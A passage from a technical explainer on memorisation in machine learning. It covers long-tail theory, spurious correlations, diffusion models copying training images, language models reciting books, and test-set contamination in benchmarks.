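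Nikolaou uses these quantities to restate the taxonomy. Overfitting is benign if expression vanishes, tempered if it settles at a positive level, and catastrophic if the most common prediction stays wrong for some share of inputs. These definitions differ slightly from those of Mallinar and colleagues. A learner whose most common prediction is wrong for 1% of inputs can have a low error, so they would class it as tempered, while Nikolaou would class it as catastrophic. Nikolaou also proves that expression is equivalent, up to explicit bounds, to existing measures of how much a classifier's predictions vary between training sets. Measuring expression identifies where noise does harm, but it doesn't explain why one training procedure lets less noise through than another.

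Measuring expression on a single dataset requires models trained on different wrong labels. Five-fold cross-validation hides the effect of a mislabelled example because four of the five models train on it and so agree about it. Nikolaou instead trains two copies of a learner on separate halves of the data and counts how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs. This method was used to choose among six over-parameterised learners on 15 real datasets with added noise. The chosen learners' test error was on average 0.55 percentage points above the best, compared with 1.36 points for ordinary validation on held-out noisy labels, and the method took about 1.25 times as much computation. It did worse when the wrong labels were mostly in one class, because both copies then shift the boundary in the same direction and still agree.

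## What does memorisation do to predictions on new data?

Memorising wrong labels usually makes a network's predictions somewhat worse, but many memorised labels are correct. If a training set contains a single photograph of a bobsled from above, a network may have to memorise it to label it correctly. That helps if new data come from the same distribution, because they may include another bobsled from above. If the distribution has changed, memorising exceptions can do harm, because it lets a network fit its training data perfectly while relying on a rule that no longer holds.

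### Why a learner may need to memorise rare examples

Feldman notes that a class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups, such as different species in different poses. A few subgroups are common and a long tail of them is rare, so some will appear exactly once in a training set. Feldman assumes that the other examples often give no clue to the label of such a subgroup. When they give none, a learner that labels the single example correctly must have memorised it, meaning that its chance of giving the right label would drop sharply if that example were left out of the training set.

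Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples from ten equally common classes. Common subgroups make up 40% of all data, and two kinds of rare subgroup make up the rest.

| Kind of subgroup | Number of subgroups | Share of all data, each | Expected to appear exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 0.1% | 184 |
| Very rare | 10,000 | 0.001% | 99 |

Memorising an example from an uncommon subgroup corrects the prediction for about one new input in 1,000. For a very rare subgroup, the gain is one in 100,000. The training set contains one example from each of 283 such subgroups, so the learner cannot tell which are uncommon and which are very rare. On average, each subgroup makes up 0.065% of all data. A learner that guesses among the ten classes instead of memorising gets about 255 of the 283 wrong, which adds about 17 percentage points to its risk. To avoid this, it has to memorise all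 283 labels, including the 99 from very rare subgroups.

Feldman's theorem generalises the calculation. For any learner $A$,

$$\text{risk of } A \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible risk} + \sum_{\ell\ge1}\tau_\ell\, m_\ell, \qquad \tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}]}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the expected number of subgroups that appear $\ell$ times in the training set and that $A$ gets wrong, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. $\tau_\ell$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears $\ell$ times in the training set. In the example, $\tau_1$ is 0.00065, or $0.65/n$.

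Feldman also calculated a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and each of these that a learner does not fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its risk. A learner that guesses their labels among ten classes therefore has a risk about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

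The argument also covers wrong labels, if the given label is still the most likely one to be right. The only example of a subgroup may be mislabelled, but a learner with no other evidence predicts best by using that label. If a subgroup has many examples, the others reveal the correct label, and memorising the wrong one does harm. Feldman's theory therefore explains why memorisation can improve predictions, which the theorems on benign overfitting leave open. Those theorems show that fitting every label can be harmless, but in the same settings other methods do as well or better without fitting every label.

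How much memorisation improves predictions on new data depends on how much of the data lies in subgroups with a frequency of about $1/n$. If little of it does, memorising single examples barely helps. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether such theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

### Removing the memorised examples

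Measuring memorisation exactly would mean retraining a network many times without each example in turn, which takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with far fewer. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, so about 2,800 networks were trained on any given image and about 1,200 were not. An image's estimated memorisation score is the first group's accuracy on it minus the second group's, with a standard error below 2 percentage points. They did the same with 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

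On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them cut test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images cut it by about 2.6. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual and mislabelled ones. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

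Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to look for individual training images that changed the prediction for an individual test image. They counted a pair if both images belonged to the same class, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
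| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on one training image only | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Almost all the benefit of these training images therefore went to a few similar test images, as Feldman's theory predicts.

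Some of the effect comes from how people collected the datasets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. In more than 80% of the pairs the increase was smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different series.

Most memorised images had no such visible benefit. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a score above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them, or 6%, appeared in a pair. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, likewise distinguishes rare examples that improve some test prediction from those that improve none, although a learner is likely to memorise both. The small number of pairs is weak evidence that the other images are useless, because a subgroup with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among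 10,000 test images.

Later work supports the link between memorisation and rarity. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal test on language tasks and also found that removing memorised examples hurts performance more than removing random ones. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compared Feldman and Zhang's scores for CIFAR-100 with a geometric measure of how well the rest of the training set covers each image. Images with high memorisation scores tended to have the poorest coverage.

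### Suppressing memorisation instead

A removal test measures the value of the examples, which is not quite the value of memorising them. A network might learn something general from an unusual bobsled image even if it never fits the image's label. In 2026, Becker and colleagues came closer to separating the two by keeping all the data and adding a penalty that made it harder to identify individual training images from the network's internal features.

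On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and ImageNet has about 1,280. When Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of ImageNet, the penalty no longer helped. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, the penalty left the network unable to predict those classes at all.

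The results agree with Feldman's account that memorising helps where examples are scarce. The gain on full ImageNet is harder to interpret, because a penalty on the last layer moved the memorisation into earlier layers instead of removing it. Penalising every layer suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy.

### When the new data come from somewhere else

ERM relies on the average error on the training examples approximating the average error over their distribution $D$. ERM does not constrain predictions for inputs that $D$ never produces. In *mixup*, Zhang and colleagues argued that ERM cannot explain or provide generalisation when the test distribution differs even slightly from the training distribution. They cited the fitting of random labels and the existence of adversarial examples as evidence.

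Whether they are right depends on what "slightly" means. Suppose the probability of every event differs by at most 1 percentage point between $D$ and the new distribution $D'$. "The model gets this example wrong" is an event, so the risk of any model, even a lookup table, can change by at most 1 percentage point. This is the case if, for example, a new camera supplies one photograph in a hundred and the rest still come from $D$.

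Two distributions $D$ and $D'$ can also be close in the sense that $D'$ consists of photographs from $D$, each changed too slightly for anyone to see. $D$ might still never produce the altered photographs, so the model's error on $D$ does not limit its error on $D'$.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker usually keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks trained by ERM are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they memorise.

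Memorising label noise can make a model more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to its inputs, even when it barely affects the error on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, a linear model stored the noise of 1,000 labels in 99,990 directions of tiny variance, which added only about 1% of the noise variance to its error. The stored noise forms a weight vector of length about $10\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Ordinary inputs have almost no component along this vector. But an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 along it, about 2% of the input's length, changes the prediction by $\sigma$. This raises the squared error from a few per cent of the noise variance to about 100% of it.

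The same happens to a model that confines each wrong label to a narrow spike. Suppose inputs lie at random between 0 and 1, 1% of the training labels are wrong, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.01. With 1,000 training examples, there are about 10 spikes, and about 18% of inputs lie close enough to one for the attack to succeed. With 10,000 examples, there are about 100 spikes, and the attack succeeds on about 86% of inputs. More data makes this model less robust, while its error on unaltered inputs stays close to zero.

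This calculation assumes that training examples lie close together, which is much less true of photographs than of points on a line. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that fitting label noise raised the networks' error on adversarial examples, but that removing the noise was not enough to make a network robust.

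Small changes to the input can greatly change a model's output even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of 3,072 independent inputs, each with variance 1, divided by $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 55$. A model that has learned this rule perfectly has an output with standard deviation 1. Raising every input by 0.02 raises the output by $0.02\times55 = 1.1$, because the small changes add up. The correct answer changes by the same amount, so the model is still right. But if a person, who would ignore such small changes, decided the correct label, the same model would be wrong. Memorised noise is therefore not the only cause of adversarial examples.

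### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where some networks relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used two datasets to study how model size affects errors caused by spurious correlations. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair, and gender is a cue because few of the men are blond. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a cue because most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers divided each dataset into four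 groups by label and cue, and reported the error on the group where it was highest.

They trained the models on an objective weighted so that each group counted equally, regardless of its size.

| Dataset | Model | Training error, worst group | Test error, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks large enough to fit all the data | 0% | Over 60% |
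| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had a lower average test error on both datasets, but they failed on images of blond men and of waterbirds against land backgrounds. They had fitted the training images of these groups without learning a pattern that worked on new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models end up with the solution that requires the least memorising. In their simulation, the cue agrees with the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples and is almost free of noise, whereas a rule based on the real features alone would be wrong about 16% of the time. A model that follows the cue therefore has to memorise about 300 exceptions, and one that follows the real features about 480. When the groups were the same size, following the cue would have meant memorising 1,500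 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so the weighted objective forces it to use the real features.

Without the weighting, models trained by plain ERM had a high error on the worst group whether they were small or large. Over-parameterisation therefore removed the benefit that weighting gave smaller models, which is a narrower finding than "bigger networks rely more on spurious cues".

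### How memorising removes the reason to learn

Bayat and colleagues proved a related result for plain ERM with a linear classifier. If inputs contain only a real feature and a cue, a classifier that fits the training data perfectly must use the real feature, because the cue is wrong for some examples. If each input also has enough random detail of its own, the classifier can use that detail to fit those examples, and it follows the cue on new inputs.

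Suppose a training set has 90 photographs of animals whose background matches their species (cows on grass, camels on sand) and 10 whose background does not. Cows have the label $+1$ and camels $-1$. The real feature equals the label, and the background cue is $+5$ for grass and $-5$ for sand. Each photograph also has random detail that is orthogonal to the detail in every other photograph. The minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent from zero reaches, gives these outputs for a new cow.

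| Squared length of the random detail | Contribution of the animal | Contribution of the background | New cow on grass | New cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no detail) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | ±0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.28 | ±0.56 | 0.83 | −0.28 |

All three models fit all 100 training examples exactly. The last one fits the exceptions by using each one's own detail to make up the difference between −0.28 and 1. It has no stored correction for a new cow on sand, so it classifies the cow as a camel. This failure doesn't show up in the training error, and it would barely show up in the test error if only a tenth of test animals stood on the wrong background.

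Memorisation makes a model rely more on spurious cues, but a model can pick up such a cue without it. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear regression with a ridge penalty. With no penalty and many more examples than weights, the fit does not rely on the cue. Adding the penalty makes it do so, and they proved that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance on the cue still increases with the penalty.

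For example, suppose the label equals the real feature, the cue has a correlation of 0.8 with that feature, and both have variance 1. Without a penalty, the fitted weights are 1 on the feature and 0 on the cue. With an effective penalty of 0.5, they are about 0.53 and 0.25, because spreading the weight over two correlated features makes the weight vector shorter. On data from the same distribution, the cue makes up for some of the signal the penalty removes. If the cue is no longer correlated with the real feature, it only adds error. Bombari and Mondelli also showed that an over-parameterised model with random features behaves like regression with such a penalty, even without an explicit one.

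### Equal test scores, different behaviour

If every cow in the training distribution stood on grass and every camel on sand, a network that recognised animals and one that recognised backgrounds would have the same training and test error. Shown cows in the desert, the first network would always be right, while the second would mistake them all for camels. A task is underspecified when predictors with the same training and test error can give different predictions on other inputs. The regression on the single example $(2,1)$ was also underspecified, since three perfect fits predicted 0, −10 and 5 for the input $(1,-2)$.

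D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same network on ImageNet repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test images but differed much more on images with altered contrast or coarser pixels. The researchers found similar differences in medical imaging, for example when they tested networks on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

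Comparing several networks can reveal some of these differences. Attri and Guth cite work showing that, on data from the training distribution, the rate at which independently trained networks disagree closely tracks their error. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy after a distribution shift, because 20 networks that have all learned to rely on grass will make the same errors.

### Memorised parts in new combinations

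Memorisation can also help when test data differ from training data. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model whose inputs each contain a few features from a very long list. They tested it on inputs combining several features that each appeared only once in training, and never together. Under their conditions, the minimum-norm fit recovers each of these features from its single example. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, each rare feature adds an error of about $\sigma^2$, so a combination of $t$ of them adds at most about $t\sigma^2$. The error nearly vanishes when the labels are clean.

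They also trained networks to add three handwritten digits, replacing some digits with characters from other alphabets that each appeared exactly once in training. A network that processed the three images separately before combining them could handle new pairs of these characters if it had memorised the training data. It did much worse when strong weight decay prevented memorisation. A network that processed all three images as one picture also did much worse. The network had to memorise the characters, but its architecture determined whether it could recombine them. Linear models and sums of digits are simple cases, and recombining objects in real photographs may be harder.

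### How plain ERM holds up

Bayat and colleagues compared ERM with several methods designed for distribution shift on four standard datasets. The table shows ERM next to group distributionally robust optimisation, which uses group labels during training to minimise the error of the worst group. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation as a cue. The CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as a cue.

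| Dataset | ERM, average accuracy | ERM, worst group | Group method, average accuracy | Group method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.2% | 73.8% |

ERM had higher average accuracy on three of the four datasets but lower worst-group accuracy on all four. Failures on the worst group barely affect the average because that group is often tiny. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA, so misclassifying half of them lowers average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

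ERM is much harder to outperform when the new data come from a different source and nobody has labelled the groups. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with methods designed to generalise to unseen sources, such as sketches after training on photographs. When all the methods were tuned with equal care on seven collections of datasets, none clearly outperformed ERM. Many earlier gains had apparently come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

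Models that are more accurate before a distribution shift also tend to be more accurate after it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but the best models on the old images were generally still the best on the new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same close relationship across many models and several shifts, including satellite images from later years. The relationship was weak for some artificial corruptions and for microscope slides from a new hospital.

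The mixup claim is therefore only partly right. ERM alone cannot explain generalisation to slightly different data, but the lookup table shows that it cannot explain generalisation to data from the same distribution either. The claim that ERM cannot provide generalisation to slightly different data is too strong. Networks trained by ERM usually keep most of their accuracy on freshly collected images, and the more accurate networks usually remain more accurate than the others. They fail when an attacker chooses how to alter the input, or when a cue that predicted the label in training no longer does.

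## Do language models and image generators memorise in the same way?

Language models and image generators are both trained by ERM, and the exact minimum of their training objective is a model that can only copy its training data. Image generators seem to miss that minimum mainly because copying takes much longer to learn than making good images. Language models usually miss it because they have too few weights to store their training text. Both still reproduce some training data, especially items that occur many times.

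### The lowest training error means copying

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Each training step takes one of the $n$ training images, $x_i$, multiplies its pixel values by a number $a$ below 1, and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ scaled by a number $b$. The network $f$ receives the result and has to estimate the original image. Its empirical risk at that noise level is

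$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\|f(ax_i+b\xi)-x_i\|^2$$

Engineers usually have the network estimate the noise instead, which is equivalent, because subtracting the noise recovers the image.

This risk cannot reach zero, since two training images can lead to the same noisy image $z$. Under the squared loss, the best estimate is the average of all training images, each weighted by the probability that it is the source of $z$:

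$$f^*(z)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(z)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(z)=\frac{e^{-\|z-ax_i\|^2/2b^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|z-ax_j\|^2/2b^2}}$$

To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a little towards the network's estimate while lowering the noise level. Suppose there are two one-pixel training images, with values $-1$ and $1$. Halfway through, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, a noisy value of 0.2 gives them weights of 0.29 and 0.71, so the estimate is 0.42. Near the end, with $a=0.995$ and $b=0.1$, the same noisy value gives an estimate of 1 to fifteen decimal places.

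Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which a training image receives more weight as the sample gets closer to it, and so pulls the sample more strongly. Every run ends at a single training image. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) compares this result to nearest-neighbour retrieval.

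According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), the number of images the exact minimiser needs to generalise grows exponentially with their dimension, so more data would help only in impossible quantities. In experiments at realistic sizes the exact minimiser still failed to generalise, although some researchers had hoped that real images would need fewer examples because they vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

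A classifier can fit a wrong label in a narrow spike around a training input without harm, because new inputs almost never land there. An image generator that has reached the exact minimum of its training loss, however, always reproduces a training image. Marion and Wu (2026) therefore argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot both fully memorise its training data and generalise, and that the theory of benign overfitting does not apply to these models.

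### Networks that see only patches

A network might miss the minimum because its architecture cannot compute the formula above. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, in which each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input and the same detectors apply everywhere. They derived the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It has the same form as the formula, but compares patches instead of whole images. Each pixel moves towards the values at the centres of the training patches that most resemble its surroundings, wherever in the training images those patches occur. Distant parts of the picture can copy different training images, so the result is a new image made of training patches.

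Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact minimiser generates only these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted denoiser can generate any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, such as one with stripes two pixels wide.

Kamb and Ganguli started the restricted formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting images. They set the patch size for each stage of sampling by measuring the trained networks. For two kinds of convolutional network and four datasets, including CIFAR-10, the formula accounted for a median of 89% to 96% of the variation in pixel values. On faces, a version that keeps each patch in its original position matched one of the networks better, perhaps because eyes and mouths always appear in similar places. The formula also reproduced mistakes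 such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a garment forms without information about how many legs the rest has.

Many image generators also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median fell to 77%, compared with 48% for the exact minimiser. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to diffusion models for discrete data, such as sequences of tokens.

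Researchers disagree about the source of the locality. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it can come from the statistics of the data as well as from the architecture, and that a formula combining both gives the most accurate predictions so far. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) concludes that neither data statistics nor locality alone explains the new images, and that other details of the architecture matter a lot. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the same kinds of network copy training images when the training set is small and training is long.

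### Copying starts later with more images

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured how closely the set as a whole resembled real photographs. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

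Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which gives the following approximate times.

| Training images | Steps until images are good | Steps until copies appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 8,192 | 0.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 32,768 | 0.1 million | 9.8 million |

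Each training step used 512 images, so the network had trained on every photograph about 150,000 times, with fresh noise each time, before it began to copy. A convolutional classifier needs only about 36 passes through the data to memorise random CIFAR-10 labels.

Larger training sets still postponed copying when every step used the whole set, so the delay is not only due to the network seeing each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the exact minimiser, which is very jagged at low noise levels when there are many training images. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and here the smooth part is close to the best denoiser for the whole distribution. The jagged part takes longer to learn as the training set grows. They derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed.

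Doubling the network's width roughly halved both of these times, so the size of training set needed to avoid copying stayed about the same. Marion and Wu ran a similar test on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with networks of 3 million to 201 million weights. The training time before copying began was again proportional to the number of images. Larger networks copied sooner but also made better images beforehand, so a simple ratio of capacity to data cannot explain both effects. Marion and Wu think it is largely settled why large diffusion models don't copy, because with so many training images copying would take longer than any reasonable training budget. The evidence comes from small images, and they acknowledge that some of it may not hold at larger scales.

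The usual measures of image quality cannot detect copying. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the generated images were about as close to the test set as to the training set on these measures, even as the network went from making new images to copying, because the two sets are so similar overall. Comparing models trained on different data works better. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that such models produce nearly indistinguishable outputs when they generalise, but each model's outputs reveal its own training data when it memorises.

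Large image generators still copy some individual images. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes how Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from text-to-image models, and lists duplicates in the training data among the causes of copying that later studies found. An image with many duplicates counts for more in the empirical risk, so fitting it reduces that risk more.

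### Language models cannot store most of their text

A language model predicts the next token from the text before it. Most long passages occur only once in a training set, so the exact minimiser of the empirical risk would assign probability 1 to the token that followed such a passage. It would reproduce training documents, just as the exact denoiser reproduces training images.

Language models rarely come close to this minimum. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, whereas the network that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels had 33 weights per image. Such language models are not over-parameterised, and because training usually goes through the text about once, most passages appear only once.

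Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704. No string helps to predict another, so a model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits only by memorising some of it. As the researchers added strings, the total number of memorised bits rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

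The number of bits a model can store per weight depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier studies, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on its own transformers and found about 0.8. The conclusion for large models holds for all these values. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights can store about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if all 16 bits of every weight stored training text, that would be less than 0.01 bits per token.

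Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, which has patterns to learn. They measured how much a model had memorised a passage by how much better it predicted the passage than a reference model trained on far more text. Memorisation increased with the size of the dataset until the data contained about as much information as the model could store, and then decreased. Test loss peaked near the same point and then fell, as in double descent. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to use patterns that many passages share. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages from a 32-token prompt about as often as unseen ones, which suggests that they succeeded only where the text was predictable.

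### Which passages language models recite

A model can store a few texts in full even if its capacity per token is low. A novel of 100,000 tokens needs at most about 1.6 million bits, while a model with 70 billion weights can store about 250 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights for memorised passages from 200 books. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this from a new starting point about every ten characters. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as memorisation, a threshold that requires an average probability of about 87% per token. As a check, they tested books published after the models were trained, and found nothing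 above the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of books, but the share varied greatly between books. For three models and two novels, the table shows how much of the text each model could reproduce in 50-token pieces with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
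|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* almost word for word from the book's first few words. Longer prompts uncover more memorisation. The share of *Beloved* that the model could reproduce rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so these measurements are lower bounds on memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also found long copied passages in commercial models.

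Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation than long ones. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the accepted minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The note criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other books. That figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and the prompts were summaries that often contained phrases from the book. Cooper accepts the paper's matches of several hundred words as real memorisation, but they do not support the claim that models could reproduce most of a book.

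The books that models memorise best are often famous ones, which probably have more copies and quotations online. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition directly by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into web text up to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of this text. Recall rose with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so recall depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the data.

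When the larger model was trained on the smaller collection, sixteen copies of a biography were enough for it to identify a missing personal detail with nearly 100% accuracy from a prompt containing the rest. When popular and obscure books appeared equally often, the models memorised them about equally well. This supports the view that models recall famous books because those books are repeated in the training data.

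### Test questions in the training data

Test error estimates risk only if the test examples played no part in training. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where many test sets are public, so a model may have trained on the questions later used to test it. In the Hubble experiment, inserting test questions into the training data just once raised accuracy on those questions in three test sets, but mostly not on other questions from the same sets. On a test that asks models to fill in a missing word, models trained on multiple-choice versions of the questions did worse on those questions than on ones they had never seen.

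*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions from 20 test sets in four public models that had not yet been fine-tuned. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the correct answers. The table shows how often this happened for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and how each model's average score on all 20 test sets changed when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong.

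| Model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average score, leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh because it marks every leaked question as wrong, including those the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, and the lower score almost certainly understates its ability to program. The adjustment can also be too lenient, because a model may have memorised questions that it did not write out.

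Altered questions avoid both problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated a comparison by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of attempts at the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's rates were 83.8% and 68.0%. These drops do not prove that the tests leaked, because the altered tasks may be harder, or the developers may have trained on similar tasks but not on the test items themselves.

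Rules that appear only in a test's hidden grading code are more specific evidence. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's reasoning included possible examples of such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. Some may be good guesses. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, the model produced all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but music textbooks give similar ranges.

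A test score can also be unfair when the training data are clean. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes "search-time contamination", in which a model with web access finds the questions and answers online during the test.

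## What reduces memorisation, and at what cost?

Empirical risk measures a model only at the training examples, so a model can fit a wrong label at one point and make any prediction nearby. Most remedies for memorisation either require a good fit in a region around each example or end training before the fit is complete. Both approaches change which model training produces and can reduce accuracy on some inputs.

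### From points to neighbourhoods

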